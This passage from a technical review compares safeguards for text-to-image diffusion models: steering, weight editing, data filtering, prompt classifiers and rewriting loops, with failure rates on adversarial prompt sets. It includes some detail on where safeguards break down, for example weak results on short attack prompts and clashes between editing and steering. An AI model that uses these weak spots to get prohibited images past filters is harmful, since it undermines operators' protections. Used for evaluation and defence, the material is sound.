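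| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7 percent | 20.7 percent | 46.9 percent | 22.6 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1 percent | 16.4 percent | 42.3 percent | 23.7 |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5 percent | 13.7 percent | 16.7 percent | 21.0 |
| ESD (weight editing) | 45.6 percent | 42.2 percent | 62.8 percent | 27.4 |
| RECE (weight editing) | 17.7 percent | 28.4 percent | 65.1 percent | 33.9 |

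Adding a second method to SLD or SAFREE helped in every case, and the three additions ranked in the same order on all three sets. The results also depend heavily on the test set. RECE did better than SAFREE on the two smaller sets but worse on the largest. The best combination on MMA-Diffusion still failed on one prompt in six.

Some of the differences rest on very few images. On Ring-A-Bell, with one image per prompt, SAFREE's 2.5 percent failure rate with Decoupled Safety Control is two failures in 79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 9 percent), and its 5.1 percent rate with Safety-Guided Flow is four (1.4 to 12 percent). These results don't establish which combination is better. The MMA-Diffusion results do, because the gap there is 25.6 points, with an interval from 22.4 to 28.8.

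The 0.6 cut-off also hides borderline pictures. On Ring-A-Bell, the average nudity probability of SLD's images was 57.3 percent, higher than its attack success rate of 48.1 percent. Even if every failure had a probability of 1, the images that passed would still have averaged about 0.18. A service with a lower cut-off would have counted more failures.

Choi and colleagues tested Concept Removal Guidance separately. It lowered the rate to 16.4 percent on MMA-Diffusion, almost the same as the best result in the table, and to 5.9 percent on UnlearnDiffAtk. The unprotected rate on UnlearnDiffAtk was 65.5 percent in their test but 80.9 percent in the other, so small differences between the two sets of results are not meaningful.

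### Reprinted rows and real replications

*Decoupled Safety Control* reports exactly the same scores as Kim and colleagues' earlier paper for no safeguard, SLD, SAFREE, ESD and RECE. Image generation starts from random noise, so a fresh run would almost certainly have changed some digits. The later paper evidently reprinted the earlier results, so the matching scores aren't a replication.

Tests with different numbers are more informative. The next table compares three teams' results on MMA-Diffusion, all using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last two columns use the strong setting for SLD.

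| Safeguard | Kim and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Sakurai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 percent | 94.9 percent | 48.4 percent |
| SLD | 88.1 percent | 91.3 percent | 51.4 percent |
| SAFREE | 60.1 percent | 61.1 percent | 28.4 percent |
| ESD | 62.8 percent | 24.2 percent | 10.2 percent |
| RECE | 65.1 percent | 69.5 percent | 16.8 percent |

The unprotected model is the same in every column, so the gap between its rates of 96 and 48 percent must come from the prompts, the sampling settings or how each team counted nudity. Dividing each rate by the unprotected rate removes some of this difference. By that measure, SAFREE performed consistently, leaving 62, 64 and 59 percent of the failures. SLD removed almost none in any test. ESD left 65 percent in the first test but 26 and 21 percent in the others, so the first is probably ESD's worst result. The teams may have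 used different variants of ESD, which has one for art styles and another for everything else.

The failure rate also depends on the sampler. When Choi and colleagues switched to a deterministic sampler, the failure rate of a plain negative prompt on MMA-Diffusion rose from 45 to 60 percent, while that of Concept Removal Guidance fell from 16 to 10 percent. A published rate therefore applies to the whole configuration tested, and an operator who changes any part of it needs new measurements.

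### Quality scores that miss the damage

Nearly all these studies measure picture quality on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The results show how much a safeguard lowers picture quality for ordinary users, but not whether someone whose prompt triggers it gets a sensible picture or a ruined one.

The problem is worst for methods that intervene selectively. A safeguard that leaves harmless prompts alone will score well on harmless captions, however it handles harmful ones. T2S2, for example, seldom corrects anything on COCO captions, so its good FID there barely reflects the abstract textures that Sakurai and colleagues saw among its failures.

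FID has its own problems. SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control scored 21.0, better than the unprotected model's 25.0, although safeguards aren't meant to improve image quality. Kim and colleagues attribute a similar gain with their method to greater variety among the images, and warn that the improvement may not be noticeable. FID also depends on the number of images. SLD with Decoupled Safety Control scored 32.7 on 10,000 captions and 26.5 on the full set of 30,000. Choi and colleagues compare their images with the unprotected model's output instead of photographs, so their FIDs can't be compared with the others.

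A safeguard can achieve a low detection rate and still seriously damage image quality. In Sakurai and colleagues' tests, a weight-editing method called GLoCE left nudity in at most 1.3 percent of images on all five prompt sets, which would have put it first. But its FID on harmless captions was 84.8, compared with 12.9 for T2S2 with the larger budget. The standard scores would have missed this damage if it had affected only images from the prohibited prompts.

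### Classifiers that err in both directions

Kil and colleagues found that image classifiers such as NudeNet and Q16 can classify a ruined picture as safe. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, so it should pass a picture with no recognisable body, and probably pure noise too. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with faces, the classifier's results for sparse repellency "deceptively suggest successful negation", because many of the pictures were badly degraded.

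False alarms are common as well. Q16 was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from "immoral" to "moral", and it flags any image it predicts would fall in the lower part of the scale. In the I2P test of SLD, Q16's false-positive rate was about 9 percent. Schramowski and colleagues rejected Stable Diffusion's own safety checker for their measurements because it raised too many false alarms.

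These errors matter more because they affect some safeguards more than others. For *Decoupled Safety Control*, five doctoral students labelled 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images per method without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Judge | SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7 percent | 16.9 percent | 42.3 percent | 16.7 percent |
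| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2 percent | 12.1 percent | 48.7 percent | 6.9 percent |
| People | 44.1 percent | 15.3 percent | 47.9 percent | 13.1 percent |

NudeNet's count of unsafe pictures was about a third too low in the first column and slightly too high in the second and fourth. With SLD, it understated the advantage of Decoupled Safety Control over Safety-Guided Flow, which was 13 points by NudeNet's count and 29 by the human count. On CoPro, Q16 instead overstated the benefit of adding Decoupled Safety Control to SAFREE. Inappropriate content fell by 42 percent by Q16's count, from 15.3 to 8.8, but by only 18 percent by the human count, from 13.0 to 10.7.

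### Results from an old model

Most of these figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, and they don't carry over predictably to newer models, partly because the same prompts produce different amounts of prohibited content. Ren and colleagues' high-share nudity prompts produced nudity in 81 percent of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 17 percent from Stable Diffusion 3. For the high-share harm prompts, the rate of harmful images fell only from 77 to 64 percent. A prompt set that tests central content on one model may therefore produce mostly harmless images on another.

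A safeguard's effect also varies with the model. SLD cut the share of recognisable characters from 97 to 8 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 100 to 96 percent on Stable Diffusion 3. The Stable Diffusion 3 rates with safeguards are all multiples of 1/28, so each probably rests on about 28 images. Sakurai and colleagues found a similarly small effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where SLD's strong setting reduced the share of images with recognisable prohibited characters from 84 to 75 percent. The maximum setting reduced that share to zero, but it also lowered recognition of permitted characters from 84 to 63 percent.

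SAFREE's results on Stable Diffusion 3 are mixed. In Kim and colleagues' test on the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, SAFREE lowered the attack success rate from 30.4 to 27.8 percent, a difference of two pictures, while their own method lowered it to 20.3 percent. In Choi and colleagues' test on MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE cut the rate on Stable Diffusion 3 from 49 to 13 percent, a much larger reduction than it achieved on the older model.

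Two methods have done better on newer models. Adding Decoupled Safety Control to SAFREE lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate on Stable Diffusion 3 to 3.8 percent. Concept Removal Guidance cut the MMA-Diffusion rate from 49 to 2 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 44 to 2 percent on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. These results are encouraging for nudity, but they don't show how the methods handle a subject with no nearby substitute, such as a gory wound.

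### A test procedure

An operator can avoid most of these problems with a test of the system as it will actually run.

1. **Fix the configuration.** Use the production model, sampler, number of steps and complete list of prohibited concepts, along with any language model that rewrites prompts.

2. **Write prompts in pairs.** Each pair has one version with the prohibited content and one without it. Include plainly worded requests as well as prompts built to defeat safeguards, and cover every prohibited category. For each pair, have someone decide whether the content is central or incidental, because the prohibited share can't settle that.

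3. **Measure the prohibited share.** Turn the safeguard off, generate at least 20 images per prompt, and group the prompts by the result. Five images are too few. A prompt with a true share of 0.5 has a 19 percent chance of producing four or five prohibited images out of five, but less than a 1 percent chance of producing 16 or more out of 20.

4. **Draw a fresh baseline.** Some prompts enter the top group by luck, so their share will tend to fall when the operator generates new images. Every prompt in Ren and colleagues' harm subset had scored at least 80 percent to qualify, yet the subset averaged 77 percent in the main test. Without a new baseline, the safeguard would get credit for that drop.

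5. **Turn the safeguard on.** Use the same prompts and the same starting noise as the fresh baseline, with many different seeds. (A seed is the number that determines the starting noise.)

6. **Score collapse, safety and fidelity separately.** First ask whether the image is a coherent picture, then whether it contains prohibited content, and then whether it matches the permitted version of the prompt. Classifiers can do most of this work, but people should label a random sample from each safeguard, including images that the classifier passed.

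The results belong in separate rows for each group, because success means something different in each.

| Group | What a good result looks like | What an average would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Low share, incidental | Almost every picture safe and close to the unsteered one | Unnecessary changes to harmless pictures |
| High share, incidental | Safe pictures that still match the permitted version | Safe pictures that ignore the request |
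| High share, central | Safe, coherent pictures, even if little of the request survives | Prohibited pictures, or collapsed ones counted as safe |
| Low share, central | Safe pictures, including when the model follows the prompt well | Safety that comes from the model's inability to draw the subject |

The last group is easy to overlook. A model that can't draw a banned emblem will look safe on every prompt that asks for it, but the next version may draw it well.

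### How many images a test needs

A small failure rate per image becomes a large one over repeated attempts. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

SLD with Decoupled Safety Control failed on 6 percent of the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts. At that rate, ten attempts have a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of producing at least one prohibited picture. The best combination on MMA-Diffusion failed on 16.7 percent of prompts, which raises the chance to 84 percent.

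Attempts with the same prompt aren't independent in this sense, because the safeguard fails far more often on some prompts than on others. In the extreme case, an average failure rate of 6 percent could mean that it always fails on 6 percent of prompts and never on the rest. Ten images from one randomly chosen prompt would then have a 6 percent chance of including a failure, rather than the 46 percent expected if attempts were independent. But anyone who found one of the bad prompts could get a prohibited picture every time. The procedure calls for many seeds per prompt because the average alone doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in certain prompts.

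A safeguard with a perfect test score can also fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the probability that 79 independent prompts produce no prohibited pictures is (1 − p)⁷⁹, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches 3.7 percent. The usual shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives 3.8 percent. At a failure rate of 3.7 percent, a user would have about a 31 percent chance of getting at least one prohibited picture in ten attempts. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, an operator needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

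Images generated from the same prompt with different seeds aren't fully independent trials. If m images come from each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) · ρ. With 79 prompts, 50 images each and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,950 images are equivalent to about 366 independent ones. Adding prompts improves the estimate of the average failure rate, while adding seeds improves the estimate for each prompt. Even 50 clean images from one prompt are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6 percent for that prompt. To get an interval for the average that accounts for the correlation, the operator can resample whole prompts instead of single images, as *Decoupled Safety Control* does for MMA-Diffusion.

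Classifier errors need a correction too. If the classifier misses a fraction m of prohibited pictures and wrongly flags a fraction f of safe ones, then

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

With a false-positive rate f = 0.09 and a miss rate m = 0.05, an observed rate of 13 percent corresponds to a true rate of 4.7 percent. If f is really 0.11, the true rate is 2.4 percent. Because an error of two percentage points in f roughly halves the estimate, the operator needs enough human labels on the safeguard's own output to estimate f precisely.

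False alarms distort worst-case figures more than they distort averages, because the worst of many prompts is often the one whose images the classifier most often flags wrongly. With 200 "shocking" prompts, SLD's expected worst case approached 100 percent even at its maximum setting. Schramowski and colleagues blame this largely on Q16's false positives, so they reported only the worst of 25 prompts in their main results. An operator can inspect the images from the worst prompts directly. Twenty prompts with 50 images each make 1,000 pictures, the number that five people labelled for each method in the MMA-Diffusion test.

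## Combining steering with changes to the model

Some operators can change the model as well as the sampling process, either by training it on data with less prohibited content or by editing its weights after training. Both should reduce the amount of prohibited content that steering has to remove. But most steering methods rely on the model's representation of the prohibited concept, so removing that representation could also stop them from working.

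### Steering depends on what the model knows

SLD steers image generation away from the model's own prediction for a list of unsafe terms. A model trained without any images of blood would have no useful prediction for "blood", so SLD would have no particular direction in which to steer. For this reason, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data.

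Their own results don't show this problem. They also ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 2.0, the version with filtered training data. On I2P's sexual prompts, the maximum setting cut the share of flagged images from 35 to 6 percent on version 1.4 and from 29 to 5 percent on version 2.0, a reduction of about 83 percent in both cases. On the "country body" prompts, filtering and SLD together also left less nudity than either did alone.

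The combination performed better on both tests, but its lead on the sexual prompts was one point, well within the classifiers' error. Across all seven categories of harm, it had no advantage, with 10 percent of images flagged on version 2.0 and 9 percent on version 1.4. This is unsurprising because the filter targeted only sexual content.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is also a weak test of the warning, because it could still generate a lot of nudity despite the filter. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 417 of its images for the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. The filter also did not apply to the text encoder, which other developers had already trained. The model still connected words for nudity with pictures of it, and SLD depends on that connection.

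### What cleaner training data achieves

Two versions of Stable Diffusion differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of filtering the training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model repeatedly and varied only the training images. They used an automatic classifier to label nearly 8 million images, of which 1.2 percent were unsafe, then removed the unsafe ones or added duplicates of them. Each model generated 10,000 images, from 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 unsafe or adversarial ones.

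| Unsafe share of training images | Training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, unsafe prompts | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 million | 16.6 percent | 18.3 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 1.2 percent | 8 million | 20.6 percent | 22.8 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 5 percent | 8 million | 25.5 percent | 28.2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 9.6 percent | 9 million | 26.4 percent | 29.2 percent | 0.5 percent |
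| 1.2 percent | 1 million | 21.5 percent | 23.8 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 9.6 percent | 1 million | 26.2 percent | 29.0 percent | 1.5 percent |

The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The models in the second and last rows were trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the one trained with fewer safe images produced more unsafe pictures. The effect levels off at higher proportions. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6 to 5 percent reduced unsafe output by less than a point, while removing the last 1.2 percent reduced it by four. Operators who filter should therefore filter thoroughly. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

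About 1 percent of images from safe prompts were unsafe regardless of the training data, so Friedrich and colleagues conclude that filtering makes no difference to ordinary users. The "country body" results suggest otherwise, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced far less nudity than version 1.4 on those innocently worded prompts. Both findings can be true if the 1,000 safe prompts include few such ambiguous requests. The main models were also trained on AI-generated pictures, which may not reproduce the association between nationality and nudity found on the web.

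### The floor that remains

The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for 18 percent of the unsafe prompts. Mislabelled training images explain little of this. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that passed four classifiers, the overall rate fell from 16.6 to 13.6 percent. Even that drop may be partly chance, because the clean model's rate ranged from 11 to 20 percent when they repeated training and generation with other random seeds. The rate rose to 23.1 percent when they used real photographs instead of AI-generated images. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model can combine separately harmless parts into unsafe pictures.

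The text encoder accounts for some of the floor on unsafe images. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to unlearn unsafe content. When trained on filtered data, the model produced 14.7 percent unsafe images with ordinary CLIP and 9.6 percent with SafeCLIP. Changing the encoder reduced unsafe output more than filtering the data did, but it has to happen before training, because the image network is trained on the output of one particular encoder.

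Filtering helps much more with nudity than with violence. Removing the original 1.2 percent of unsafe images cut nude pictures by 40 percent, from 4.5 to 2.7 percent of all outputs. Violent pictures fell only from 5.5 to 5.0 percent, which could be due to chance, so an operator worried about gory wounds can expect little from filtering at this level.

Later training can also undo most of the gain from filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, all of which the classifiers had rated safe. The unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent for the clean model and from 20.6 to 26.6 percent for the model with 1.2 percent unsafe data. This reduced the advantage of filtering from 4 percentage points to 1.3.

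They didn't run SLD or any similar safeguard on these models, but two of their smaller experiments bear on steering. In one, they drew 16 images from the clean model for each of 256 prompts. About 57 percent of the prompts never gave an unsafe image, 40 percent sometimes did and 2 percent always did. So π was below 1 for nearly all the prompts, and steering should have a chance of working on those. In the other, they subtracted a general "unsafe" direction from the prompt's vectors, which is a cruder method related to SAFREE's projection. The unsafe rate barely changed, going from 15.6 percent to 16.8 percent. Removing one direction from the text evidently isn't enough for this model, whose encoder is a language model.

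### Editing the weights with ESD

Yusuf and colleagues recommend filtering the training data when unsafe data are not a small minority, but this requires training a new model. Weight editing modifies a finished model and takes far less compute.

ESD, the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, trains negative guidance into the model. A frozen copy of the original supplies n, its prediction with no prompt, and u, its prediction for the unwanted concept. ESD then adjusts the model until its own prediction for the concept matches

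n − η · (u − n)

where η sets the strength. In the earlier example, n was 0.2 and u was 0.32, so with η = 1 the edited model learns to predict 0.08 when the prompt names the concept. Ordinary guidance then exaggerates that difference and moves the picture away from the concept.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it mostly affects prompts that name the erased concept. ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so it is better suited to removing nudity.

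Stronger edits harm other content more. At a strength of η = 1, ESD-u removed 83 percent of nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 percent. At η = 10, it removed 92 percent and lowered accuracy by 34 percent. Erasing a whole class of object does more damage. Over ten such edits, recognition of the erased class fell from 78 to 13 percent, but recognition of the other nine classes fell too, from 78 to 63 percent. The edit sometimes removed only a distinctive part, such as the cross on a church, and left the building.

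Because ESD learns from negative guidance, it may inherit the same limits. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests this is why ESD works poorly on a concept as common as nudity, and notes that negative prompts, SLD and SEGA had similar trouble. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a model trained to generate images in a few steps also has classifier-free guidance built into its predictions, which may distort the direction that ESD relies on.

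### Editing the weights with RECE

RECE needs no training run. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built it on an earlier method called UCE, which changes the matrices that cross-attention uses to read the prompt. UCE chooses a new matrix W to make this total as small as possible:

sum over erased terms of ‖W·c − W₀·c*‖² + 0.1 · sum over kept terms of ‖W·k − W₀·k‖² + 0.1 · ‖W − W₀‖²

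Here W₀ is the original matrix, c is the vector of a term to erase, c* is the vector of its replacement and k is the vector of a term to keep. For nudity, the replacement is an empty prompt, so the first part makes the model process "nudity" as if the user had typed nothing. The other parts limit the side effects. A formula gives the best W directly.

Other text vectors can still evoke the concept after this edit. RECE finds such vectors and erases them in the same way, repeating the cycle three times for unsafe content. It also keeps the vectors short, because erasing them without that limit badly damaged unrelated pictures. The whole procedure takes about three seconds.

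| Method | Exposed body parts found in I2P images | FID against the original model's images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | – |
| SLD, medium | 354 | 2.60 |
| UCE | 186 | 1.82 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 3.73 |
| RECE | 66 | 2.82 |

RECE did less damage than ESD by this measure. Kim and colleagues compared images with real photographs instead and found that RECE did much more damage than ESD. Formula-based edits are fast, but Novello and Tonello (2026) report in *Empty SPACE* that they also lose effectiveness on larger models such as SDXL.

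Asked for "nudity" itself, the UCE model draws landscapes or other unrelated pictures, much as if the service had replaced the prompt.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes edits that destroy a concept from edits that only teach the model to avoid it. On ordinary prompts, all seven edits tested left the erased concept recognisable in under 5 percent of images. Other tests showed that UCE and ESD had left much of the model's knowledge of the concept in place. The three most thorough edits also did the most harm to unrelated concepts, which were recognisable in only 52 to 60 percent of images, compared with 70 to 75 percent for UCE, ESD and RECE.

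### Why word-based steering can fail on an edited model

Editing a model to avoid a concept makes it harder for SLD and negative prompts to suppress that concept. Both methods rely solely on the concept's name to steer the image away from it, but after the edit the name no longer directs the model to the concept, even though the model can still draw it.

The formulas show how this could happen. After a perfect UCE edit, the model's prediction for "nudity" equals its prediction for no prompt, so the direction that SLD subtracts is zero. After a perfect ESD edit, the direction reverses. In the example above, it changes from 0.12 to −0.12, and subtracting a negative number pushes the picture towards the concept. Real edits are imperfect, so the combination may not backfire in practice, but the possibility is a reason to test it.

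Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested steering combined with model editing on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They edited the model at four strengths with DUO, which trains it to prefer safe pictures over matching unsafe ones, and then added either SLD at its medium setting or SAFREE. They used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity and 150 I2P prompts that nearly always produce images that Q16 flags.

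Another variant replaces the list of unsafe words with a learned vector. The operator collects example images of the prohibited content and fits a text vector that represents them in the edited model. SLD or SAFREE then steers generation away from that vector. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifiers judged safe.

| Content and strength of edit | Edit alone | With SLD | With SLD and learned vector | With SAFREE | With SAFREE and learned vector |
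|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, weakest | 44 | 48 | 94 | 57 | 95 |
| Nudity, weak | 72 | 72 | 99 | 68 | 96 |
| Nudity, strong | 93 | 94 | 98 | 84 | 97 |
| Nudity, strongest | 90 | 95 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| Violence, weakest | 19 | 58 | 76 | 57 | 83 |
| Violence, weak | 61 | 76 | 88 | 79 | 95 |
| Violence, strong | 75 | 77 | 81 | 79 | 93 |
| Violence, strongest | 61 | 56 | 62 | 54 | 74 |

Word-based steering added little protection against nudity, and SAFREE sometimes made the results worse. But plain SLD tripled the share of safe images on the model with the weakest edit against violence, so the paper's title is too sweeping. A weak edit presumably leaves more of the link between words and images intact.

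Shin and colleagues blame the edit for the poor results on nudity, but SLD may do poorly even without it. Choi and colleagues found that SLD's strong setting removed nothing on the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, even from the unedited model. SAFREE is better evidence that editing and steering clash, since it works fairly well on such prompts without an edit. But the proposed mechanism fits SAFREE less well, because SAFREE decides what to remove by comparing the prompt with unsafe phrases in the text encoder's space, and an edit to the denoising network alone wouldn't change that.

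The learned vector improved every result in the table. The study doesn't show how much of that gain depends on the edit, because it has no results for the unedited model, where a vector learned from pictures might also beat a list of words. The learned vector also changed the images more. For nudity with the weak edit and SLD, similarity to the original model's pictures fell from 0.74 to 0.63. Some of that change is intended when the original picture is prohibited.

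Fitting a vector takes about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and the study used 77 example images for nudity and 150 for violence. In principle, each edited model needs its own vector, but one fitted to the strong nudity edit kept at least 90 percent of images safe on the other three edited models. The operator should guard the vector and the example images because together they show what the edit was meant to suppress.

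### Choosing a combination for central content

For nudity, the best-supported combination that includes an edit is a weak or moderate edit plus steering by a learned vector. For violence, the weakest edit plus SLD and the vector was about as safe as the strong edit alone (76 and 75 percent) and stayed closer to the original pictures (similarity of 0.79 against 0.63). For nudity, the same two options performed almost equally. An operator who has already edited a model shouldn't assume that adding SLD or SAFREE with its usual word list will help.

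Filtering the training data appears compatible with steering during sampling, but there is little evidence for prompts that name the prohibited subject. The available results come from one old model and a mix of prompts that request unsafe content directly and prompts that produce it by accident. SafeCLIP reduces unsafe output even without steering, but its effect on negative prompts is unknown. An encoder that has unlearned unsafe concepts may incorrectly encode a negative prompt that names them.

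Another method keeps the original model alongside the edited one. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, use the original model's attention maps to find where an erased concept is forming, replace that region with fresh noise at one step, and let the edited model finish the picture. In their hardest test, where generation starts from the latent of a picture that already shows the concept, edited models reproduced it more than 90 percent of the time, and this method cut that rate by up to 40 percent. The test covered ten kinds of everyday object, such as airplanes, so the result may not carry over to nudity or gore. The method also needs more memory because it runs parts of two models.

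Steering by example images should in principle work on edited models. The Safe Denoiser takes its direction from stored pictures, so it doesn't rely on the model still linking a word to the unwanted concept. But Kim and colleagues tested ESD and RECE only as alternatives to their method, not in combination with it. Shin and colleagues did not try their learned vector on ESD, RECE or any model newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

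An operator considering any of these pairings should test the original model and the changed one, each with and without steering, on the same prompts and seeds. An operator who tested only the combination would miss cases like the strong nudity edit, where adding SAFREE lowered the share of safe images from 93 to 84 percent.

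## Deciding what to refuse, and how far to rely on steering in a running service

Testing gives an operator failure rates, but the operator must still decide what the service does when prohibited content is the main subject of a request. The service can refuse, rewrite the prompt, return a substitute picture, or run the prompt and check the result. Steering alone in effect returns a substitute that nobody has chosen. If the prompt asks for a close-up of a gory wound, the result might be healthy skin, an abstract texture or the wound itself.

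### Refusing before the model runs

A refusal takes almost no computing time, and the prohibited image never exists. The cost falls on people whose permitted requests resemble prohibited ones.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of the image generator the company released that year, using prompts from outside testers. Blocking prompts and finished images kept prohibited content out in 95.5 percent of tests, and the system accepted 94.1 percent of permitted requests. Letting the chat model refuse as well raised the first figure to 97.1 percent but lowered the second to 85.6 percent, which means about a third fewer unsafe results and more than twice as many wrongful refusals.

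The simplest way to choose which prompts to refuse is a list of banned words, but users can evade it with synonyms. *Latent Guard*, by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, keeps the list but compares meanings instead of spellings. The image model's text encoder converts the prompt and each listed concept into vectors. A small trained layer then weights the prompt's words by their relevance to the concept, so that for "murder" the word "murdered" gets far more weight than "a man gets". If the resulting vector is close enough to that of any listed concept, the service blocks the prompt.

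A language model wrote the layer's training data, which pairs unsafe prompts about each concept with harmless twins, such as "a man gets kissed" for "a man gets killed". Training pulls each unsafe prompt towards its concept and pushes the twin away. With the twins, the method ranked unsafe prompts that used synonyms above safe ones 91 percent of the time. Without them, the rate fell to 61 percent, where chance would give 50.

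| Test prompts | Word list | Language model | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe concept named outright | 80.5 percent | 74.7 percent | 86.8 percent |
| Synonym for the concept | 54.9 percent | 76.4 percent | 82.8 percent |
| Adversarial text in place of the concept | 58.7 percent | 86.7 percent | 82.9 percent |
| Unsafe Diffusion, a separate prompt set | 47.2 percent | 75.2 percent | 79.4 percent |
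| I2P mixed with harmless captions | 48.5 percent | 65.0 percent | 70.1 percent |

The figures are the share of prompts that each method classified correctly. Latent Guard took about a millisecond per prompt, while the language model, an older 7-billion-parameter one, took 383 milliseconds. For the last two rows, Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold on the test data, so an operator with no labelled examples should expect somewhat worse results.

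An accuracy of 86.8 percent is too low for automatic refusals. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is prohibited and the error rate is the same for prohibited and allowed prompts. Out of a million prompts, the service would correctly block 868 and wrongly block about 132,000. A stricter threshold for blocking would reduce the false alarms but let more prohibited requests through.

Latent Guard also detects only whether a concept is present. A bloody medieval battle and a close-up of a gory wound both contain blood, so a rule that refuses every match would refuse the battle too. One solution is two thresholds, a strict one for refusing and a looser one for switching on steering. The list of concepts can change without retraining, but it has to be long. When Liu and colleagues removed half of their 578 concepts, accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion fell from 79.4 to 60.0 percent.

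### Rewriting the prompt

Rewriting works best when changing a few words can make the request acceptable. But a rewriter given only text can't check what the image model produces from the new wording. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the rewriter the generated image as well.

One prompt-rewriting loop starts by generating a picture from the user's original prompt. Given the prompt and the picture, a vision-language model either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt, which the image model uses to generate another. This can happen up to three times. The vision-language model was first trained on GPT-4.1's decisions for 3,390 I2P prompts, then rewarded for pictures that Q16 rated as safe and that CLIP matched to the original prompt.

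The table shows the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged, on 300 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Steering | No rewriting | Text-only rewriter | One rewrite | Up to three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 percent | 24 percent | 18 percent | 13 percent |
| Negative prompt | 27 percent | 13 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| SLD, medium | 29 percent | 13 percent | 10 percent | 8 percent |
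| SLD, maximum | 18 percent | 11 percent | 11 percent | 10 percent |

Rewriting alone did better than SLD's maximum setting alone. With the rewriting loop running, the strength of the steering hardly mattered, so an operator who rewrites prompts can probably use weaker steering. The lowest figures are about as high as Q16's false-positive rate in SLD's test, so they can't show which combination is best.

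The loop has several weaknesses when the prohibited content is central to the prompt. Its training rewards similarity to the original prompt, which is the wrong goal if that prompt asks for gore. The 3-billion-parameter rewriter also accepted a picture in only 15 percent of cases, so most runs reached the limit, at which point the loop returns the last picture without checking it. A 7-billion-parameter version accepted a picture in 89 percent of cases. Its images followed the prompts more closely, and 16 percent of them were flagged.

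Because the loop first generates an image from the original request, the service creates the prohibited image even if the user never sees it. That may be acceptable for gore, but not for images that are illegal to make.

### Choosing a substitute and telling the user

Qi and colleagues argue against answering unsafe prompts with a refusal or a black square, because some users mean no harm and have only worded a prompt carelessly. The argument is good in the case of the "country body" prompts, where most users presumably wanted a clothed person. It is weaker when prohibited content is the whole point of the request, because the user has not worded it carelessly.

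A substitute also hides the decision from the user. Someone preparing a leaflet on wound care who gets a picture of healthy skin can't tell whether the service has a rule against wounds or the model is bad at drawing them. They may reword the prompt and try again, and every attempt is another chance for the safeguard to fail. If the service tells them that it changed the request and which rule applied, they can appeal or go elsewhere. Such notices can also help people probing for weaknesses, but they help much less if they name the rule and leave out the word or check that triggered it. Honest users still get most of the benefit.

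The table gives a reasonable default for each kind of request. These defaults are judgements based on the evidence about steering, because no study has compared whole policies of this kind.

| Request | Default | Role of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content is incidental | Generate with steering, then check the picture | Main safeguard |
| Central, with a close permitted substitute | Offer the substitute and tell the user, or refuse | Keeps the content out of the substitute |
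| Central, with no close substitute | Refuse and name the rule | Backup for requests that the prompt check misses |
| Illegal to create | Refuse before sampling starts, and report where the law requires it | Backup only |

### What OpenAI's checks catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three checks in the company's service, two before generation and one after. A language model reviews the request and can refuse it. A second model, trained to reason about images and policy, checks all text and pictures going into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The card does not mention steering during sampling. It also does not explain how the generator produces images, so methods such as SLD might not apply.

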